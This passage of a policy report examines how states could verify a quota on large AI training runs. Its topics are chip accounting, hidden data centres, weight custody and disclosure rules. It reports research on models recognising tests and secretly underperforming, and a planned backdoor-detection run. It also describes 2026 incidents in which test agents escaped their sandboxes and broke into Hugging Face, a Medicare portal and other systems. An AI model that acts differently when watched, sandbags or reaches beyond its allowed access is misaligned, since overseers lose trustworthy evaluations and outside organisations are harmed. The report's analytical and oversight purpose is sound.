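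A dangerous ability also does not prove a breach, because a run meant to study hacking should produce a model that can hack. The test is useful mainly for finding abilities that the plan did not mention.

### Models that recognise a test

Inspectors learn less from a test if the model can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models could distinguish tests from real use. It used 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether somebody genuinely needed the output. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

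The results use a measure called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest one did best:

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
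| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

In 2025, Needham and colleagues had found scores of up to 0.83 across nine models, and up to 0.95 for tasks in which the model uses tools. The two studies used different records and questions, so the rise within each family is better evidence of a trend than the difference between the two years. Even the rise within each family is somewhat uncertain, because Li and colleagues found that which model had produced a real-use record accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change the order of the models. Asking a model whether it is looking at a test may also make it more suspicious.

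These scores measure an ability that a model may never use. Li and colleagues also quote figures from 2025 that come closer to measuring what models actually do. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in a test in up to a third of some runs. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

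Inspectors can't rely on a model's answers to reveal whether it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with published weights. In all six, it found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that separated test questions from ordinary conversation, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in the model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of honesty tests gave no sign that the model had recognized a test. The strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers would mention one.

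Companies have already lost some evidence because models recognize tests. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September 2026 to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should weigh this absence alongside the findings on test recognition. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could underperform in tests without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

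A quota makes the problem worse, because the host state could train a model to fail the inspectors' tests on purpose. In response, the inspecting state could keep its questions secret and make them resemble ordinary work. Some testers have built simulated coding jobs that the models they tried could not reliably distinguish from real ones. If the inspecting state had access to the weights, it could also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks inside the secure room. A model that was hiding an ability would probably improve much faster than one that lacked it. But the host state would have to let its rival make the copy more dangerous for a short time.

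### Custody and deletion of the weights

Controlling the weights is useful whatever the run was for, because a model that never leaves a guarded room can't become a product or a weapon. Control has to begin on the first day of training, because someone who copied a checkpoint in the second week could use it even if the final weights were guarded.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and then watching that centre closely. A limit on outgoing data during the study would help. At 10 megabytes a day, which is enough for a few thousand pages of results, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 270 years, or almost 70 if it were compressed to a quarter of its size. The limit would also make it hard to collect the model's answers and train another model on them, since ten billion tokens of answers would take about 11 years to send. Guards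 would still have to search everyone who left, because someone could carry data out on a memory card.

After the study, the two states could encrypt the weights with a key split between them, so that neither could open the file alone. Splitting a key is an old and well-tested technique, but it protects only the encrypted file, so it depends on the earlier controls having worked.

Deletion gives more protection but prevents anyone from repeating the study. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists proof of secure erasure among the supporting technologies that some verification schemes need. Such a proof covers only the machines that inspectors test, so witnessed deletion is good evidence only if the inspecting state trusts the record of where the weights have been.

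The agreement could also limit which models a site may serve to customers. The host state would file a commitment for each approved model, and inspectors would repeat the computation behind randomly chosen answers. An answer that none of the approved models could have produced would reveal a violation. This check needs a tamper-evident log of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, like the one Dong describes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of a Tsinghua University research centre.

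This check is closer to practical use than sealed storage or proof of deletion, because exactly reproducing a model's answers has already worked with a four-billion-weight model. It would catch the simple case of a safety model being used to answer customers. Catching a successor with slightly different weights is harder, so approval should depend on a record of each model's earlier training.

### One safety run, judged

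Suppose the host state in the two-state example declares a run for the following May. Its purpose is to test whether a detector can find hidden behaviour in a large model. Researchers will train a model to insert security flaws into software whenever a request contains a certain phrase. A separate team that doesn't know the phrase will then use the detector to look for the behaviour.

The model will have 250 billion weights and train on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about nine days on the whole site. In unrestricted trials, the detector found the hidden behaviour in nine of ten models trained with 10^23 FLOP, but in only six of ten trained with 10^24. According to the plan, customers still use models trained before the agreement with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so researchers need to know how the detector performs at that size. Based on the trials, they expect the model to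 solve 40% of a standard set of hacking problems. They promise to delete it by 30 September and to report by the end of the year.

| Question | Compliant | Doubtful | In breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the size necessary? | Trials and the plan's reasoning support it | The host state can't explain why 9 × 10^24 FLOP would not do | Training continues to 6 × 10^25 FLOP without notice |
| Did the run follow the plan? | Engineers log a few changes promptly | They log several important changes weeks late | Nobody ever tries the detector |
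| Was the data as declared? | Sampled documents fit the declared categories | 1% are hacking exercises that the plan did not mention | The host state conceals a second set of data |
| What can the model do? | It solves about 40% of the hacking problems | It solves 55%, and the host state doesn't know why | The code shows undeclared training on hacking |
| Where are the weights? | On listed machines until witnessed deletion | The host state asks to keep them until March | A copy turns up elsewhere, or the model serves customers |
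| What did researchers report? | Results, including failures, in enough detail to check | A two-page summary | Nothing, and the host state refuses to explain |

A test that reached outside computers, as some did in 2026, would also break the plan, even if it served the declared purpose.

Some of the entries in the last column would settle the matter alone, but the doubtful ones are harder to judge. Suppose the size and data are as declared, but the model solves 55% of the hacking problems, the host state asks to keep it for six more months, and the report is two pages long. Each of these could have an innocent explanation. Abilities can appear unexpectedly as models get larger, good research can overrun, and details of a detector's weaknesses may be too dangerous to publish. The whaling judges also faced facts that proved little separately, and they decided on the evidence as a whole. By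 that standard, the host state would need to explain convincingly why the research required what the state did.

Interviews would help inspectors check a run's purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes, which have long precedent, to work well for many kinds of claims. Inspectors could ask the detector team when it received the model, how long it had with it and what it found. A host state can coach its staff, but coaching a whole team to describe months of work that never happened is harder.

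The commission might still fail to agree, so the weights should stay locked while a question is open. The agreement could also delay the next restricted run until the question is answered.

### Knowledge that nobody can take back

A host state could pass all of these checks and still gain what the agreement was meant to deny it. Its engineers would learn which data mixtures work, which settings keep a large run stable and how much computation a given ability takes, and they would remember this after the deletion. If those lessons let them reach the same ability with slightly less than a tenth of the computation, a model that once needed a full-size run of 10^26 FLOP would need less than the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and they could train as many such models as they liked.

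The whaling criteria do not answer this objection and may even give the wrong result. The judges treated scientific knowledge as the legitimate product and were concerned about the whales, so more published results would have helped Japan's case. Some of the knowledge an AI run produces is itself dangerous, so a productive research programme could be more worrying than an idle one.

One option is to set the same limits on all runs, whatever their purpose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons tests and peaceful nuclear explosions. No one then has to judge a run's purpose, which is a great advantage. But it means a smaller quota, perhaps too small for the research that justified having one.

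Another option is for both states to receive the findings from every restricted run, so that neither gains a private advantage from them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes a modest version, in which the two countries exchange testing protocols and other methods for a short list of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This seems fairly safe, but sharing training methods would help both states build the models they were trying to avoid. The state that made the run would also keep some advantage, because much of what engineers learn never gets into a report.

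Joint teams would reduce that advantage. Engineers from both countries could plan and carry out restricted runs together, possibly in the neutral data centres that the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions, which the parties would build and guard jointly. Each side would see the work as it happened, which would settle most questions about its purpose. But the state with better methods would have to show them to its rival or keep its best engineers off the team. Joint teams look most plausible for a few studies that both governments want and that don't need either country's most advanced training methods.

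How useful these replies are depends on what a government fears. If it fears that its rival will get ahead, equal limits and shared work address much of the problem, because both sides learn at similar rates. If it fears that anyone at all will learn to build such models, shared work makes the problem worse by spreading the knowledge, and the remaining options are fewer runs, smaller runs and a threshold that falls as methods improve.

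## Evidence on finding runs that were never declared

Every check in the previous two sections starts from a run or site that the host state has declared. The state could pass all of them and still train a forbidden model in another building. Inspectors cannot find such a run in the declared site's record, whether they check 380 hours or all 8,760.

An undeclared run could use a small fraction of the world's AI chips. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation would take about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, the smallest restricted run in the two-state example. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the world has around 20 million H100-equivalents, so the site would hold 0.05% of them.

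### Counting every chip

MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's paper, recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because a data centre can look like any other warehouse, while very few factories can make the chips inside it. According to *Article VI* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the advanced processors those chips need. Only ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the supply of memory.

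With access to the factories, the parties could do a subtraction:

chips unaccounted for = chips made or imported − chips found at declared sites − chips confirmed destroyed

Suppose the host state has acquired two million H100-equivalents, roughly China's total at the end of 2025. An error of half a percent in that figure is enough to hide 10,000 of them. False reports of breakage could hide more. If 5% of the chips fail each year, the host state will report 100,000 broken ones annually, and a tenth of those could still work unless inspectors see them destroyed.

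Public estimates are far less precise than this. Epoch AI estimates sales of Nvidia and AMD chips from the companies' revenue, because most chip designers do not publish exact numbers. In a separate dataset, Epoch AI counts the wafers, packaging and memory that each designer's chips use and puts the remainder under "Other". That dataset does not yet include Huawei, and two published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by 50%.

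Governments could account for future chips much more reliably. Inspectors from both states could record each chip's serial number at the factory, using cameras and spot counts like those Scher and colleagues suggest. They could then look for particular missing chips instead of comparing two uncertain totals. Chips sold before the agreement would still be hard to account for.

Knowing how many chips a factory made does not reveal who has them. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of finished chips, made by TSMC. Other large owners are unexpected even though they deceived no one. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which later founded DeepSeek, built up a stock of chips that only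 four other Chinese companies could match. All four were major technology firms, so an inspector who looked only at that industry would have missed High-Flyer.

The owner may also be in a different country from the chips. In June 2026, FDD (2026) described a loophole that had let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy restricted chips. Nobody knows how many they bought, though orders to Southeast Asia had surged over the previous year. New American guidance let companies that had bought chips without a licence keep using them for now. A host state could carry out a hidden run on such chips without having any on its own territory.

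Chips could also report roughly where they are. A chip exchanges signals with servers at known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, round trip, is at most 200 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. MIRI warns that somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide for American policymakers, lists location checks and checks on who uses the chips and what for among measures that governments could introduce in about a year. A hidden chip can still not respond, but if most others do, inspectors have far fewer chips to look for.

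### Estimates of smuggled chips

Export controls provide the best real test of chip accounting so far. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a range wide enough to fill about 130 hidden sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

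Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. One starts with alleged smuggling cases from indictments and news reports, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. The researchers lower the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raise it to account for undetected smuggling.

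The second adjustment, for smuggling that investigators missed, matters most. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If investigators noticed a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. If they noticed 10%, it is 1.5 million, and if they noticed 80%, it is about 190,000. Epoch AI's central estimate of the detection rate is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. An inspecting state would also have to guess what share of hidden chips it had detected, with no better evidence.

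The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The method's median estimate for the whole period is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the cases.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for that year. Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model, and a third estimate, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

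Trade records show routes better than totals. C4ADS (2026), a study by a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government purchasing records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and institutes had bought in about six months, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 per chip, this comes to about 500 chips, or 0.1% of Epoch AI's total for 2024 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and says its figures are almost certainly too low.

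According to news reports that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could catalogue only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^25 FLOP run in under three days. Investigators could use the discrepancy to decide where to ask questions, but not to locate the chips. Epoch AI allows that none of them may have gone to China.

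Visits can also miss diversion. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. Epoch AI still counts his 2,400 chips as smuggled.

These figures may overstate the problem under a quota, because China never agreed to the American controls and does not forbid the resale of restricted chips. A government that had signed an agreement could require its companies to report their chips. Many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres whose owners have no reason to conceal them from Chinese officials. But a government that wanted to cheat could use far more skill and money than a broker.

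### Buildings, heat and electricity

If the chips are missing from the records, the inspecting state can look for the building that houses them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI does this in the United States. Researchers learn of a site from news, rumours or existing databases, then use satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it can remove. From that, they infer how much power the site uses and therefore roughly how many chips it holds.

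The real cooling capacity can be anywhere between half and twice the estimate. Epoch AI also says that it misses obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 10,000 of them draw about 14 megawatts. A site with seven times as many would still fall below 100 megawatts.

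Power estimates for known data centres are also imprecise. If researchers estimate that a data centre uses 100 megawatts, the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 200, and the difference between those two figures could power more than 100,000 H100s. A host state might therefore find it easier to hide chips in an extra hall at a known data centre than in a remote valley. Satellite images would be unlikely to reveal the chips, though inspectors could count them if the state had declared the site.

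Governments have better satellites than researchers, and they can also look for heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared images as particularly promising because chips give off heat that is hard to mask. A builder could try to hide the heat by putting the site underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water.

Electricity use is another clue. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption to check whether officials were exaggerating it, and Wasil and colleagues suggest similarly comparing a region's consumption with its declared computing. They expect such rough measurements to reveal only large violations. A host state could put its chips inside a power station, where the 14 megawatts they draw may never appear in the grid's figures. The host also controls those figures, so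 the inspecting state would need its own measurements or a spy.

Customs data and bank records can reveal a site while someone is still equipping it. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check buyers of military equipment before and after delivery. A buyer of AI hardware could evade such checks with shell companies, older chips or domestic production.

### People who know about the site

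Any of the people who build a hidden data centre, maintain it or train the model might talk. If each has a 1% chance per year of informing the other side, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 87% with 200 people and 26% with 30. This calculation assumes that they decide independently. A careful government would choose people who are unlikely to talk, and it has good reason to keep the team small.

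Secret state programmes have sometimes been exposed early, but the scale of others has stayed hidden for years. In 2002 an Iranian exile group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz while it was still under construction. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned how large it was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, about fifteen years after its main organisation began work.

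Financial rewards can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money shared $83 million. But they were reporting a company to their own government, while an engineer at a secret state project would be reporting her government to its rival, probably at the risk of prison. A reward would be of little use to her if she could not leave the country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also lists whistleblower protection as a verification method, intended to let employees credibly confirm or contradict their employers' claims.

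Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews, because a government can stop people from contacting inspectors. The inspecting state could pick AI engineers at random from lists and ask what each had worked on that year. If a well-known engineer had disappeared from the lists, inspectors could ask to meet her. Under a 2002 resolution, United Nations inspectors in Iraq had the right to interview scientists in private or abroad, but many scientists refused to speak without a witness. A refusal is weak evidence, because people with nothing to hide may still be afraid.

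Intelligence agencies can combine these clues with intercepted messages and reports from their own agents. IFP recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing without those countries' cooperation. The agencies' current ability to do this is secret, so an inspecting state may see more than the public evidence suggests.

Several weak methods can be fairly strong together. If chip records had a 30% chance of exposing a hidden site, informants 30%, satellites 20% and power data 10%, and these chances were independent, at least one method would succeed about 65% of the time. These percentages are invented, since nobody has tested the methods against a real attempt to hide an AI data centre. The methods could also fail together, for example at a site inside a military base with its own power supply, guarded staff and chips from an unregistered stock.

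### The sixteen-chip limit

No inspectorate can follow every chip, so an agreement has to exempt small groups. MIRI's draft sets this limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. One reader of the proposal called it too strict. At 50% utilisation, 16 chips perform 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest at the time, would take

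5 × 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^10 seconds, or nearly 2,000 years

The reader thought that models of that size had not caused a catastrophe and that keeping small groups 50 years away from them would be enough. A limit of 64 chips would achieve this even if training methods became ten times as efficient. Another reader added that the largest models would not fit in the memory of 16 chips. Training the 500-billion-weight model in the previous sections takes about six terabytes of memory, and 16 H100s have 1.3 terabytes.

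The authors replied that their target was much lower, since their draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen chips would reach that in four years, or in two with faster 8-bit arithmetic, which the authors think one should assume. The reader's 64 chips would take one year, or six months with 8-bit arithmetic.

Progress in training methods also supports a low limit on chips. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, matching today's 5 × 10^26 FLOP run will take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in seven years, which 16 chips could do in under a year. A tenfold margin would be used up in little more than two years. For a quota that starts at 10^25 FLOP, a limit of 64 chips seems safe at first, because they would need about ten years to reach that threshold, but the parties would have to revise the limit as they lowered the threshold.

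Ordinary computers matter much less. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A, notes that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper laptop or phone cannot contain one. Hundreds of small chips can match an H100's speed in theory, but they are much less useful for training because they have too little memory and data takes time to move between them.

### Training spread over many sites

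A host state could divide its 10,000 chips among 20 buildings, each holding 500 chips and drawing 0.7 megawatts, about as much as a small factory. It could also split them into 625 groups of 16, each just within MIRI's limit. MIRI acknowledges that watching large data centres gives cheaters a reason to spread their training across small ones.

Sites can train a model together over ordinary network links. In one family of methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites exchange and average their changes. For a model with 200 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, each exchange involves about 400 gigabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in just over five minutes. An intelligence agency might notice the same buildings exchanging large files at regular intervals, but backups and video services also move that much data,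 and encryption would hide the contents.

According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest decentralised training run so far used only about 0.1% as much computation as the largest runs overall. If the largest runs used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the decentralised run used 5 × 10^23, a twentieth of the threshold in the two-state example. This is good evidence that training on hundreds of small, scattered groups of chips is still hard. It is weaker evidence that it would be hard for a government with 20 well-equipped buildings, identical chips and its own fibre cables.

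Spreading the chips across more sites also gives the cheater more sites that could be discovered. If each of 20 sites has an independent 5% chance of discovery, there is a 64% chance that somebody finds at least one. The chips are also missing from the records wherever they are, which is the strongest argument for counting chips instead of searching for buildings.

### Better methods and smaller runs

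Progress in training methods is the more serious objection, because it makes any fixed threshold less strict over time. Lowering the threshold each year could offset this, but the inspecting state would then have to find much smaller sites. The figures in the table are for a hidden run of 29 days, assuming that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year.

| Years from now | Threshold needed to restrict the same ability | H100-equivalents for a hidden run | Power |
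|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3,300 | 4.7 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1.6 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 120 | 170 kW |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 14 | 19 kW |

By the sixth year, the hidden run would fit within MIRI's sixteen-chip limit, and satellites and power meters would not detect it. Astral Codex Ten accepts that agreements that don't depend on trust become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, and gives this as one reason not to prolong a slowdown for many decades.

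The table may be too pessimistic. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one participant estimated that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing. If that is right, small hidden groups would gain much less from new methods than large laboratories do. The participant gave no source for the figure, so it should carry little weight in setting a threshold.

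Another reply is to slow the research itself. A critic in the same discussion argued that limits on data centres would fail if scientists could still publish a far more efficient method, and wanted penalties for spreading such discoveries. Plan A includes measures against progress in methods. Its supporters argue that new ideas leak to hidden projects but chips do not, so it is safer to let legal computing grow while holding methods back. Other participants preferred to restrict computing, which would also slow progress in methods.

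Secrecy rules would not remove the problem between governments. If each country's officials sat in the other's laboratories, as the critic proposed, both governments would learn of any very efficient method, and each could use it secretly on a small number of chips. To limit that risk, the standing commission could simultaneously lower the threshold, the unmonitored limit and the number of chips that inspectors may leave unexplained. Reducing the number of unexplained chips would be the hardest.

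### How much Plan A leaves hidden

Plan A contains the most detailed public estimates of a secret project, but commentators have given different versions of them. Astral Codex Ten writes that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and concludes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were under audit. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that states could declare. Their figure measures where the chips are, not whether inspectors would find the rest.

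The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan's policies well. The top of that range is close to Astral Codex Ten's remaining 1.5%, but that figure is a share of China's chips, not the world's. If China had a tenth of the world's AI computing, as Epoch AI's figures suggest for 2025, hiding 1.4% of the world's total would mean hiding 14% of its own, and inspectors would have found 86% of China's chips rather than 98.5%.

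The supplement's median estimate for a hidden project's computing power, before allowing for later detection, was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In one branch of the scenario, a smaller hidden project has around 500,000 when the world has about 200 million. The plan can tolerate such projects because legal projects have hundreds of times as much computing power and stay far ahead. Astral Codex Ten reports that a hidden project would need more than a decade to produce an AI that could give its owner a decisive advantage.

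A quota gives much less protection, because it also holds back legal runs. At 40% utilisation, 1.5 million H100-equivalents can complete a run of the maximum permitted size, 10^26 FLOP, in about two days, and 500,000 can complete one in about six days. In a year, a project with 1.5 million could make about 190 such runs, or one run 190 times the permitted maximum. A participant in the debate over Plan A similarly argued that 100,000 hidden chips might matter a lot during a long halt to AI development, even though they would matter little under Plan A itself.

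Published estimates address how long a hidden project would need more than how long it could stay hidden. One commentator put the chance that spies would discover a secret project at over 70% in a world that had dismantled its AI chip factories. They also expected most of the hidden chips to fail after about five years of use, so a longer project would have to find replacements. The plan's team expects better lie detectors and monitoring to rule out hidden projects by 2040, but nobody can count on those today.

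Suppose a secret project has a 70% chance of being discovered over ten years, and the risk is the same every month. That would worry a government whose project needed a decade, but the chance of discovery during a 29-day run is only about 1%. If buying the chips and preparing the site take two years at the same monthly risk, the chance of discovery before the run begins is 21%. The inspecting state therefore has its best opportunity to discover the project while the other side is still acquiring chips and fitting out the building.

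## What present AI reporting rules and incident disclosures show

Searching for hidden sites is slow and uncertain, so the inspecting state would rely heavily on the host state's own reports. AI developers already report on themselves under several laws. In 2026 some also had to explain how their AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) had got into other organisations' systems. Both kinds of report give some idea of how complete and prompt an honest declaration would be.

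### What developers have to report

The existing rule most like a declaration is in the European Union's AI Act. A developer whose general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the same threshold as in the two-state example, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The notice can therefore be due before training starts. If a company determines on 1 February that a run beginning on 1 March will exceed the threshold, it should notify the Commission by 15 February. The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, but the developer doesn't have to justify the run or get permission for it.

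The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, including the developer's own figures for FLOP, training time and energy use. It can test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly covers models for the European market. It exempts models made solely for scientific research and systems used only for military or national security purposes, and many runs under a quota would probably fall under one of these exemptions.

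California's frontier-AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest permitted run in the example is exactly 10^26 FLOP, so a host state could use its whole quota without training any model the law covers. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Threshold | Before a run | Afterwards | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
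| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold | Documents on request; serious incidents without undue delay | Commission can test models and impose fines |
| California | 10^26 FLOP | No notice of individual runs | Report on each released model; regular summaries of the risks of internal use; critical incidents within 15 days of discovery | Attorney general can sue |
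| New York, from 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | No notice of individual runs | Safety incidents within 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator |
| US order of 2023, now rescinded | 10^26 FLOP | Current and planned training | Results of safety tests; who holds the weights and how they protect them | Reports to the Commerce Department |

Illinois has added an audit requirement, so someone other than the developer examines the developer's account of itself. An audit would be most useful for verifying a quota if the auditor could compare the company's statements with the raw records of its chips' activity.

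President Biden's October 2023 executive order came closest to what a quota needs. It covered hardware as well as runs, requiring companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, the size of the declared site in the example. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would look six months ahead. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, so there is no record of how well companies would have complied.

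None of these rules caps the number of runs or requires a developer to state a run's purpose and someone to check it. Their definitions of an incident also have gaps. California's mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, plus models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into another company without injuring anyone might not qualify.

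### How long disclosure took in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet through a service that supplied them with software packages. They then used passwords and keys they found online to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, in search of help with the test.

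OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed timeline of the incident. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. It found the link on 20 July, when keys its agents had collected turned out to match ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and it made the incident public the next day.

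The Australian case took much longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June. According to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the more widely reported figure of 84 days, which comes from dating the breach in American time and the email in Australian time.

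Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported that month. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. The public learned of it from Reuters in early September. In a milder case from April, an agent meant to work only with local files put some on the public internet to share them with other agents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes this case as one of six that OpenAI published on 16 September.

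| Case | Event | Developer found it | First disclosure | Event to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July to Hugging Face; 21 July to the public | 9 days | Same day; 1 day to the public |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September to the agency | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Date unclear | 30 July | Three to four months in all for the earliest | |
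| OpenAI, files put online | April | Date unclear | 16 September | About five months in all | |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Spring | Date unclear | Early September, by Reuters | Several months in all | |

Five cases at two companies can't give a reliable average. Each is known only because a victim, a reporter or the developer's own search uncovered it. The table omits incidents that nobody has found, so the true delays are probably longer. The Indian Express adds that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months afterwards.

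These companies also weren't behaving like a state determined to cheat. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed most of the incidents themselves, even if late. The cases help show how an honest host state might fall behind on its reports, but they are almost no use for estimating how long a dishonest state could keep a secret.

### Why an honest developer may not report

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Around 26 May one internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the package service. They shut down and rebuilt that copy of the service, and testing resumed two days later. According to OpenAI's report,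 the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

So the company had most of the facts, but they were spread over several teams. A declaration would have the same problem, because the official who signs it can report only what others have passed on, and they pass on what they recognise as important.

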